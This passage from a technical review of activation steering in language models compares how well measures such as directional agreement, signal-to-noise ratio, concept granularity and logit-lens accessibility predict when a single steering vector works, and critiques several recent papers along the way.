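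Later results have narrowed the gap without changing the leader. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched the units of Gemma's sparse autoencoders to tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting. Their intervention sets unit i to a chosen value α and restores whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The reconstruction errors cancel, which leaves

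h′ = h + (α − zᵢ) dᵢ.

This is again steering with one vector, except that an activation which already has some of the concept gets a smaller push.

The result shows that some dictionary directions steer well, but Jørgensen and Hansen chose units that were likely to do so. They discarded units that scored poorly on a measure known to predict steering, and kept the 50 best matches of the rest. Someone who starts from their own concept may find no such unit, as with most letters of the alphabet. Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. (In MAxBench, the curve through all seven weekdays did beat prompting on one model, but that benchmark also rewards variety.) The comparison with prompting is still the relevant one for practical use, but we learn less about geometry from it, since a prompt can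 change every activation in a different way.

### What a working vector shows

Suppose that a concept has many parts, such as a hundred different fears, and that moving from neutral text to part k requires the displacement

Dₖ = c + rₖ,

where c is common to all the fears and rₖ is specific to one. Let c have length 1, and let the specific components be at right angles to c and to each other. If each rₖ has length 0.2, any two displacements have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the concept is nearly homogeneous. If each has length 2, the similarity is only 0.2, and the fears form a hundred widely separated clusters.

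In both cases, the average displacement is almost exactly c, because averaging divides each specific component by a hundred. Steering with this average adds what the fears have in common at full strength. If a judge checks only whether the answer sounds afraid, and later layers compute that from c, the vector gets the same high score in both cases. The scores would differ only if the judge also checked what the fear was about.

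A vector that steers a concept successfully therefore shows that the concept's forms share a component and that later layers respond to it. That component is often all a user wants, and it explains how one vector can steer toxicity or fear even if the concept's region is split into separate parts. It is less useful for recognising every form of a concept or producing a particular one. The effect also varies between inputs and datasets, and the average effect hides how much.

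The 512 concepts would allow a direct test of whether fear is homogeneous, because each fear already has its own vector. If the vectors for fear of marriage, insects and buttons are nearly parallel, fear is close to homogeneous in this data. If they share only a modest component, a researcher could steer with that component alone and with the remainder alone, to see which produces expressions of fear and which produces text about buttons. The prompts would need varied wording, because repeating the phrase "afraid of" would give all the vectors a shared component that has little to do with fear.

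## Persona, truthfulness and safety datasets: what predicts steering

Tan and colleagues found that steering often backfires on individual questions. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an AI assistant's personality and attitudes, and tested them in Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen 1.5-14B-Chat. Many vectors moved the models toward the wanted answer on average, but the steerability slope varied widely from question to question in every dataset. In several datasets, steering pushed the model away from the wanted answer on nearly half of the questions.

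The slopes mostly formed one cluster in datasets with high steerability, but often formed two in datasets with low steerability, sometimes with one cluster below zero. The answer format partly explains this. Each question offers two options, A and B. Tan and colleagues made each letter the desired answer equally often so that the vector would not simply represent a letter, but some vectors still worked much better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B.

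Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the wanted answer on every question and 2 to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of the wanted answer then change by +2.5 when it is A and by −1.5 when it is B. If A and B are the wanted answer equally often, the vector helps by 0.5 on average but makes the wanted answer less likely on half of the questions. Balancing the letters removes this push toward A only if the letter's contribution to the vector is equally large in both arrangements. Such a push can't be the only reason steering fails on some questions, because in some datasets the answer format explained little of the variation.

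For behaviours that no vector steered, Tan and colleagues suggested that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or may represent it as several separate behaviours. The second possibility is a failure of homogeneity. They also found that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation of steerability between Llama and Qwen was 0.77, or 0.59 when they added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts. But they compared only two models, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course*, found substantial variation when they tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models. Still, if the dataset matters so much, some measurement of its activations might predict how well steering will work.

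### Agreement and separation along the steering line

Braun looked for such measurements in experiments with Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across individual datasets.

For question i, let Δᵢ be the activation with the wanted answer filled in minus the activation with the unwanted one, so that the steering vector v is the average of the Δᵢ. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the vector:

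c = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ · v / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖).

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and close to 0 if they have little in common. It tests the homogeneity of the differences rather than of the concept region. The differences can be identical even when the region is large and scattered, because each question can move both of its activations far from those of other questions.

The *discriminability index* measures separation along the steering line. Braun projects all activations onto the line through the two class averages and computes

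d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the projected activations with the wanted and unwanted answers, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with unequal variances, d′ is 1.26 along the difference in means and 2.11 along the best separating direction.

Both measures correlated significantly with the average effect of steering, with the dataset's steerability rank, and (negatively) with the share of questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so a measure can correlate significantly with steering and still predict it imprecisely.

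Separability along the *best* direction was less informative. Braun also projected the activations onto the directions found by logistic regression and by linear discriminant analysis, which divides out the covariance as in the Gaussian example. In his examples, the two classes of activations then overlapped very little, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. The d′ from discriminant analysis did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering line. This isn't surprising, because he measured separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the directions, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear direction could have separated even randomly labelled activations. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever projection one uses, but his results support this much better for the steering line than for discriminant analysis.

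### What low agreement can mean

Directional agreement is closely related to the length of the steering vector. If all the differences have the same length L, then

c = v · v / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖ / L,

because the average of the Δᵢ is v. Differences that disagree cancel in the average and leave a short vector. Braun measured the inverse of this ratio, the typical length of a difference divided by the length of the vector. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable, which corresponds to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. So even in the best cases, a single question's difference was typically about 60 degrees away from the vector.

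Braun takes low agreement as a sign that one direction does not represent the behaviour well. But the answer format can also produce it. Let b be the displacement for the behaviour, the same for every question, and let a be a displacement at right angles to b that depends only on the letter. The difference is b + a when A is the wanted answer and b − a when B is. If both cases are equally common, the average is b, and

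c = ‖b‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²).

If a is 3.9 times as long as b, the agreement is 0.25, even though the behaviour itself is perfectly homogeneous. Comparing only questions with the same wanted letter would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering either. Braun built vectors from small samples of pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. If agreement is high, they should resemble it closely, since there is less to average out. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 for both the most steerable dataset and one that ranked 32nd out of 36. The lower-ranked dataset's differences must therefore agree about as well as the top one's, yet the model hardly responds to their average in the intended way.

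### Seven kinds of prompt

Braun then tried to get better vectors by changing the training prompts. He could fill in the answer, as before, or precede the question with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with five worked examples. Used alone or in combination, these options give seven kinds of prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, even though they came from the same questions.

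Even so, no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. All seven helped on average, but each moved between 29 and 43 per cent of the questions the wrong way. Datasets that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others.

Two vectors can be almost at right angles and still steer equally well. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but if the average output depends only on the first coordinate, both have the same effect on it. In the real model, the other components probably matter for single questions, because the correlations between kinds of prompt were much more mixed question by question, and sometimes negative.

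The comparison also comes close to an experiment on whether directional agreement makes steering more reliable. Prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer produced differences that agreed far better in direction. For the dataset ranked 34th, vectors from small samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the full vector when Braun filled in the answers, and some pointed partly the opposite way. With instructions, the average was 0.99. If higher agreement made steering more reliable, the instruction vectors should have steered much better, but they did not.

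One explanation is that every pair contains the same two instructions, so the differences all include the effect of those instructions and agree even if the model doesn't represent the behaviour uniformly. Braun notes that the test may also have favoured the filled-in answers, because it always used the same plain multiple-choice questions. In any case, agreement is useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of prompt, but not for choosing between kinds of prompt.

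Braun infers that better training data cannot make these behaviours reliably steerable and that they probably need more than a constant vector. The results suggest that rewording the prompts is not enough, but they don't rule out a better constant vector, because all seven vectors were computed as differences in means. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 also added multiples of a single vector and scored more than twice as high for steering as difference in means.

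### Four measures in six models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, by Bhattarai and Alhanai, extends the search for predictors to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets: 26 on personas, such as agreeableness or willingness to defer to authorities; five on kinds of truth, from definitions ("A triangle has three sides") to facts within fiction; and seven on safety topics such as privacy and mental health. For each dataset, they built a vector at every layer from half the questions and measured steerability on the other half.

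They compared four measures, all computed before any steering. One is directional agreement. The other three are:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio.** This is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes:

R = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where the trace tr Σ adds up the variances of all coordinates.

- **Manifold capacity.** Take the convex hull of each class and project both onto randomly chosen subspaces with N dimensions. The capacity is 2/N for the smallest N at which a hyperplane still separates the projected hulls with high probability. Two single points stay apart on almost any line, so N is 1 and the capacity is 2. Large hulls that lie close together need more dimensions and have a lower capacity.
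- **Intrinsic dimension.** Bhattarai and Alhanai estimate how many independent coordinates the differences Δᵢ need locally, using each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In D dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x^(−D). The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions.

The table shows how these measures correlated with steerability. The first two columns give the range of correlations across the six models, with each combination of dataset and layer as one data point. The last two give rank correlations for all models together, after removing average differences between layers or between datasets.

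| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, controlling for layer | Rank correlation, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

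The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement predict steering about equally well. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, and it had the highest ordinary correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six.

Controlling for layer tests whether a measure predicts which datasets are easy to steer at a given layer, and the three better measures all do this fairly well. Controlling for dataset tests whether a measure predicts which layers are good for steering on a given dataset. These rank correlations are lower, and they may still overstate how well the measures predict good layers. If separation and steerability both peak in the middle layers for every dataset, they will correlate even if neither reflects anything specific to the dataset. Controlling for both dataset and layer would remove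 this shared pattern.

The correlations are also less certain than they would be if every data point were independent. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the 38 datasets give 1,216 combinations of dataset and layer, but neighbouring layers have similar activations. The reported 95 per cent interval for Llama's signal-to-noise correlation is 0.65 to 0.74. With 38 independent observations, a correlation of 0.7 would have an interval of about 0.49 to 0.83.

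Of the four, manifold capacity is the closest to linear separability, since it depends on whether a hyperplane can separate the two convex hulls and how easily. The signal-to-noise ratio R can be low even when the classes are almost perfectly separable. If both classes have the same variance in each of D dimensions, then d′² = 2D · R. With 4,096 dimensions, a ratio of only 0.01 gives a d′ of about 9, at which the classes practically never overlap. Datasets that steer badly may therefore still be linearly separable.

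The poor result for intrinsic dimension is easier to explain, because the estimate depends only on the distances between the differences Δᵢ. Adding the same vector to every Δᵢ changes the steering vector by that amount but leaves the distances, and therefore the estimated dimension, unchanged. The estimate therefore contains no direct information about the steering vector. Like Euclidicity, it describes only the local shape of the data. Its correlation with steerability was negative for the persona datasets and positive for the truth and safety datasets, so it gives no general rule for predicting steerability.

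### Longer vectors

None of these studies scaled the steering vectors to a common length, which makes the correlations hard to interpret. If the logit difference responds roughly linearly, then

steerability ≈ ‖v‖ · s,

where s is the average response to a push of length one along v. The signal-to-noise ratio contains ‖v‖² in its numerator. Now imagine that every dataset has the same response s and the same variance within classes. All the vectors then point in equally good directions, but some are longer. Ranking the datasets by signal-to-noise ratio would give exactly the same order as ranking them by steerability, and a user could remove the differences by choosing a larger steering strength for the short vectors. Directional agreement has the same problem, because it equals ‖v‖/L when the differences have equal lengths.

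Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the two parts of the ratio separately on the persona datasets. Squared length alone had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.74 with steerability, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the whole ratio. In the smaller Qwen model, squared length alone did as well as the ratio or better. In the two Llama models, the ordinary correlation with steerability was close to zero for squared length (−0.03 and 0.12) but 0.70 and 0.65 for the ratio.

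This suggests that length explains part of the result but not all of it. Even the Llama figures are inconclusive, because they pool all layers. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so adding a vector of the same length changes them proportionally less in a late layer. Dividing by the variance corrects for this, which alone could make the ratio a better predictor than raw length. A clean test would be to give all vectors at one layer the same length and check whether the ratio still predicts the slope.

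Braun's count of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence that the vector's direction matters too. As long as the response is linear, the vector's length doesn't affect the share of these questions, and this share was lower for datasets with higher agreement and separation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect remains open. A model's clear distinction between, say, risky and cautious choices could produce both well-separated activations and a strong response to steering. The studies also measure success as a change in the scores of two answer tokens, the same narrow format that produced the vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai cite earlier work in which such changes generally accompanied changes in free text, but they did not check this for their own vectors or test whether the models still wrote fluently.

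### Recovering an artificial direction

Why might separation predict steering at all? To find out, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. Each activation is

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ,

where v₀ is the concept's direction and the vᵢ are between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of other directions, of which only 20 to 120 are active at a time. The classes differ only in the average value of α, by a gap δ. For each setting they drew 400 pairs, computed the difference in means v, and measured *recovery*, the cosine similarity π between v and v₀.

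The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement had rank correlations with recovery of 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.43 for manifold capacity. The ratio correlated much less with the number of active directions (−0.33) and almost not at all with their overlap (−0.01). Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the ratio predicts steering because it reflects how well the computed vector matches the true direction.

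But a correlation close to 1 almost follows from the definitions. Let T be the total variance within the two classes. With n independent pairs, the difference in means is δv₀ plus a random error whose average squared length is T/n. In many dimensions the error is nearly at right angles to v₀, so

π² ≈ δ² / (δ² + T/n) and R ≈ (δ² + T/n) / T.

Combining the two gives

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(nR).

For a fixed number of pairs, recovery therefore increases with the ratio. With 400 pairs, recovery is about 0.71 at a ratio of 0.005 and 0.87 at a ratio of 0.01. The number of active directions affects recovery only through T, and their overlap hardly affects it.

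In this artificial data, the only source of error is sampling, which more data would fix. Sampling error is probably not the main problem in real models. For most of Braun's datasets, the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, and he normally used 250. A vector can therefore estimate the average difference very accurately and still steer badly. To study this, the artificial data would need a direction that differs between the classes but isn't the one that controls the output, such as a direction for the answer letter in an unbalanced set of questions.

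### The cost of finding a layer and a strength

Braun used the same layer and strengths for all behaviours, so some may have looked hard to steer only because these settings did not suit them. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They searched over both layer and strength for 20 concepts, such as humour, flattery and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote free text, and another language model rated it from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The search aimed to maximise the average of the two ratings.

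For each concept, they used five pairs of opposite instructions and 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. The steering vector is the average of these differences over the tokens of the model's response. To choose layers, they instead took differences at the last token of the prompt and computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs. Layers with high average similarity were more likely to steer well at some strength, and their position varied by concept.

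Robertson and colleagues then limited an automatic search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement. The average number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best score in a run fell from 13.7 to 8.2, or about 40 per cent, while the best score hardly changed. This reduction matters because each trial requires the model to answer 100 questions and a judge to rate the answers. However, part of it may come simply from having fewer layers to search, and a search over 15 layers from the middle of the network would be a good comparison. The 95 per cent target is also easier to reach than it sounds, because coherent text without any trace of the concept already scores about 50.

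Some concepts remained expensive to steer. To explain them, Robertson and colleagues introduced *concept granularity*,

G = γ / A,

where A is the average similarity over all pairs of differences and γ is the average over pairs that share a question but have different instructions. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, G is 1.2, and the direction depends noticeably on the question. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, higher granularity went with more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and a lower best score (−0.46).

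These correlations are moderate, each explaining about a fifth of the variation, but vector length is less likely to distort them. Granularity depends only on angles, and the search could choose any of nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, so a short vector was not necessarily at a disadvantage. The correlations are some evidence that homogeneity matters for how well a single vector can steer, not just how long the vector is.

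Granularity can be low because the wording of the instruction has a large effect. Pairs from the same question always have different instructions, whereas a fifth of the pairs from different questions share an instruction, which tends to make them more similar. On Gemma 3 27B, granularity ranged from 0.73 for hallucination to 1.18 for constant references to the media, and half of the concepts had values below 1. Leaving out the pairs that share an instruction would isolate the effect of the question.

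Robertson and colleagues also broke down the variance of the directions. On average, 42 per cent came from the question, 16 per cent from the instruction, and 42 per cent from the combination of the two. Pure noise would attribute about 20 per cent to the question, because there are 100 questions and only five pairs of instructions. The question still has a real effect beyond that, and the effect tended to be large for the same concepts across models.

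Limiting the search to layers with high agreement noticeably hurt the result in 8 of the 60 cases, by almost 11 points in the worst one. In most of these cases, agreement at the end of the prompt peaked at a different layer from agreement during the response. Robertson and colleagues suggest comparing these two layers before the search, and searching more layers if they differ.

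## Factual concepts: separable at every layer, steerable only at some

On factual questions, a linear probe can separate activations in layers where steering has no effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave language models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", which have one correct next token. A probe classified the activations with more than 93 per cent accuracy at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, but steering with the difference in means had no effect in early layers and almost none in the middle layer. To predict where steering will work, Billa compares the activations with the model's own output layer, whereas measures like the signal-to-noise ratio compare two groups of activations with each other.

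### Reading a layer through the output

A transformer turns its last activation into logits by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens*, introduced in 2020 by the blog post *interpreting GPT*, applies the same two steps to the activation h of an earlier layer:

logits = W_U · norm(h).

For example, when GPT-2 was given the input "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" as the most likely continuation, then the correct "oregressive" at later layers. The lens can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. But as the post points out, a network could rotate its coordinates at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

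Billa's score, *A_lin*, is the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest logit in the lens. It needs no training, and guessing would score almost zero because Gemma has about 256,000 tokens. The score is the main part of the *Linear Accessibility Profile*, which adds two numbers per layer. One is the *probe gap*, A_mlp − A_lin, where A_mlp is the score after a small trained nonlinear network has corrected the activation. The other is how strongly the later layers amplify a small random change to the activation.

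### Choosing a layer

To steer, Billa picks one answer as the target, such as "November" among prompts that continue a sequence. The vector is the difference in means between prompts with this answer and the rest. Adding it to the other prompts should make "November" more likely, and the steering effect is the rise in that probability. The table gives the effect in Gemma for four ways of choosing the layer. (Two families have only three or four prompts with the target answer, so they have no entry for the probe.)

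| Example prompt | Peak A_lin | Effect at best layer | At layer with highest A_lin | At next-to-last layer | At layer with best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 0.71 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| "The opposite of hot is" | 0.51 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| "hot is to cold as big is to" | 0.45 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| "2 + 5 =" | 0.69 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
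| "Paris is the capital of" | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

A_lin was zero up to layer 15 in all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Excluding the last layer, the layer where A_lin peaked was the best or nearly the best one for steering. The lens can be misleading at the last layer, and the rule fails on geography if that layer is included. But always steering at the next-to-last layer, which requires no measurement, would have worked equally well on three families and reached 92 and 79 per cent of the best effect on the other two.

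Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate worked very badly for sequences but reached 87 per cent of the best effect for arithmetic. When a probe is more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, tiny differences decide which layer ranks first, so choosing a layer this way is close to arbitrary.

Within each family, A_lin had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the steering effect across layers. Both quantities rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the correlation over all families to 0.51. In three of the five families, the effect correlated even more strongly with the amplification of random pushes than with A_lin (−0.99 for arithmetic), so a quantity can evidently predict which layers steer well without containing any information about the answer.

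Billa also steered from London to Paris, using 20 prompts for each city. Steering at layer 22 of Gemma made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13 left the text unchanged.

If the few remaining layers change the representation little, steering here with a vector that lines up with the row of W_U for "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely, much as in Park and colleagues' account of the last layer. This is close to editing the output directly, so we learn little from it about how the earlier layers represent the city.

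### Choosing a concept

It would be more useful to predict whether a concept can be steered at all. Across families with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, peak A_lin did not correlate significantly with steering (0.18). Billa therefore built 25 families that were more uniform. Each has two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, with about 22 items per answer and four wordings of the prompt. In five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B, peak A_lin had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with each family's largest steering effect, across the families with usable data (24 on Gemma, 23 on the other models).

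Much of this correlation comes from concepts with very low A_lin scores. On Gemma, eight of the 24 concepts had a peak A_lin below 0.02, and steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01 for each of them. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B (nine concepts) and 0.52 on Gemma (twelve concepts), and neither is statistically significant. On Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, it was still 0.84 to 0.93. A low score is good evidence that this kind of steering will fail. Among concepts with higher scores, A_lin predicts which ones steer best well on some models and poorly on others.

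The score is also ambiguous when there are only two answers. If the lens gave "even" for every number, it would be right about half the time without distinguishing even numbers from odd ones. None of the 24 concepts on Gemma scored above 0.495, so a constant answer could in principle produce any of these scores. In that case, A_lin would measure whether the model expects one of the two words at this point in the text, rather than whether it represents the concept. On Llama, the score for continents was 0.70, which a constant answer can't reach. Reporting the accuracy for each answer separately would resolve the ambiguity.

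Parity, one of Billa's two exceptions, looks like such a case. Its A_lin was 0.27, but steering barely made "odd" more likely. When Billa passed the steering vector through the lens, "odd" ranked 13,440th among tokens. If the lens gives "even" for both kinds of number, the difference in means cancels whatever produces that word, and the vector may be unrelated to "odd".

The other exception, gender, is doubtful. In the discussion, Billa reports a steering effect of 0.012 and explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But the full list of concepts gives gender an effect of 0.151, the third largest on Gemma. The distinction between plants and animals is a clearer exception in that list, with an A_lin of 0.489 and an effect of only 0.038.

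Simpler measures might predict steering as well as A_lin does. The lens found the right answer far more often when Gemma went on to give it (A_lin of 0.47 to 0.95) than when Gemma did not (at most 0.17), so the model's own accuracy could predict steering without any lens. Vector length might also predict it. For ten families, Billa lists the length of the steering vector, which ranges from 2.4 for natural against artificial to 149 for arithmetic. By my calculation, length has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the steering effect in these ten, compared with 0.55 for A_lin. Ten families are too few to rank the two predictors, but vectors of equal length would again allow a cleaner test.

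A_lin scores from one model can also predict steering in another. Scores from Qwen-1.5B predicted steering in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.85. Screening concepts this way takes little compute, but the correlation also suggests that the score depends a good deal on the prompts and answer words, and less on how a particular model arranges its activations.

### Why separation is cheap

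Billa explains the probe's success by the number of dimensions: in 2,304 dimensions, logistic regression can separate any two groups. Cover's counting theorem of 1965, the source of the count for the ten digit clusters, makes this precise. Take p points in N dimensions and assume that they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of ways to label them with two classes so that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes is

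C(p, N) = 2 · Σ binom(p − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points can be extended to the new point in at least one way. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling can be extended in two ways. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, which means that there are C(p, N − 1) such labellings. Hence

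C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum. If the hyperplane has an offset, as in an ordinary probe, N + 1 replaces N. For the four animals in a plane, the formula then gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two that no line can produce are "striped" and its opposite.

With one activation for each item, a two-answer concept gives 44 points in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The sum then contains every binomial coefficient binom(43, i), and these add up to 2⁴³. C is therefore 2⁴⁴, which covers every possible labelling, as with Braun's 500 activations. The same is true of the 176 points from all four wordings and of the five families in the table, which have 348 to 831 prompts each, because these numbers are all well below 2,304. The share of labellings that are separable falls to half only at 4,608 points, twice the number of dimensions.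 It drops quickly around there, from about 99.9 per cent at 4,400 points to 0.3 per cent at 4,800.

However, the theorem applies only to the points used to fit the hyperplane. Billa's 93 per cent comes from five-fold cross-validation, which tests each probe on the fifth of the data left out of its training, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain it.

Unequal class sizes might explain the probes' high accuracy. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts in the steering experiment had "November" as their answer, so a classifier that never predicts it is 98 per cent accurate. The same strategy would be 90 per cent accurate for geography, 88 for arithmetic, and 99 for the other two families. Billa doesn't specify whether the probes used the same groups. If they did, an accuracy of 93 per cent is unimpressive, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, would be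 a better measure.

The probe may also detect information from the prompt rather than the answer. If a list of months ends with "October", the next month is "November". A single attention layer can copy information about "October" to the end of the prompt, where a probe can detect it long before the model has computed the next month. The difference in means at that layer would then mostly represent "October". Adding it at the end of another prompt may do nothing, because later layers can still retrieve the original month from its earlier position. Gupta and colleagues did change Llama's output by steering at layer 2, but they changed the representation of the token that names the day. So steering at early layers may fail partly because it changes the wrong position.

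### Is the answer encoded nonlinearly?

Billa uses the profile to distinguish three situations. If A_mlp is low, the answer isn't in the activation and no method can steer towards it. If both scores are high, the difference in means works. If A_mlp is high and A_lin is low, Billa calls the concept "nonlinearly encoded" and suggests methods such as sparse autoencoders.

The name for the last situation doesn't follow from the scores, because A_lin tests only one linear map, the output layer's. If an early layer stored the answer as the last layer does, but with the coordinates rotated, A_lin could be zero even though another linear map would read the answer perfectly. If a linear probe really distinguishes the target answer from the rest at 93 per cent, that distinction is linearly decodable but not aligned with the output layer. Choosing the right token among 256,000 is harder, so the full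 answer might still need a nonlinear readout. Billa acknowledges that the lens measures alignment with one projection rather than linear decodability in general. The suggested remedy is also odd, because steering with a sparse autoencoder unit usually means adding a fixed direction too.

A fairer test for nonlinearity would compare the nonlinear correction with a linear one trained on the same prompts. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a method that comes close to this, the *tuned lens*, which corrects for differences between layers. In an example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible predictions in layers where the plain lens did not. When Billa applied it to Gemma, the score for geography at layer 22 rose from 0.26 to 0.70. The answers became readable two to five layers earlier, so a linear correction accounts for part of the probe gap.

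Part of the gap may come from the nonlinear network itself. It recovered the right answer for every geography prompt, although Gemma answered only 60 per cent correctly. The network may have decoded information that Gemma encodes but does not use, or it may have learned some of the facts from its own training prompts. For sequences, it only needs to learn a short table of which word follows which. This would explain why it recovered most answers at layer 1, 18 layers before A_lin rose above 0.1.

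The tuned lens was a much poorer guide to steering than the plain one. For analogies, selecting a layer with it gave layer 21, where the steering effect was only 8 per cent of the best. Its correction helps us read the answer from an activation, but doesn't change how the later layers respond when we add a vector. To predict that response, we need to know how a change at layer ℓ affects the final activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the *Jacobian lens*, which averages the derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation h at layer ℓ over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ, and the lens computes W_U · norm(J_ℓ h). Leaving normalisation aside, adding a small vector v then changes the logits by W_U J_ℓ v on average. The plain lens in effect replaces J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which is reasonable near the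 output but not twenty layers before it. It would be worth testing whether W_U J_ℓ v predicts steering in the early and middle layers.

### A vector for the task instead of the answer

Some vectors steer very well in layers where the logit lens does not detect the answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied *function vectors*, which direct a model to perform a task on a word in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations on 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models and counted a method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 per cent. For the lens, the right token only had to appear among the top ten.

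Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in ten, and only the lens in three. Where both worked, they often worked at different depths. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best around layer 14 on average, while the lens first found the answers at layer 24.

The most striking example is less reliable. For capitals in the base version of the same model, steering at layer 4 reached 88 per cent accuracy, while the lens peaked at 5.6 per cent, at the last layer. But the lens at the last layer is the model's output, so the unsteered model almost never ranked the right city among its ten most likely tokens. That is surprising for prompts such as "The capital of France is". A token mismatch may be the cause, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens. Billa had to correct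 a similar problem with digits in Mistral, and in Billa's test the lens gave the right answer for 68 per cent of geography prompts on the same Llama model.

The general pattern still conflicts with a rule that steering works only where the lens can read the answer. The vectors' different purposes help explain the conflict. Billa's vector pushes towards one answer, such as "Paris", whatever the prompt is about. A function vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't contain the answer. It can only change what the later layers do with the country, so enough layers must remain to produce the answer. When Nadaf passed function vectors through the lens, the result was mostly unrelated word fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy. A personality trait or a mood is probably more like a task than a single answer, which may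 be why steering such concepts works well in middle layers.

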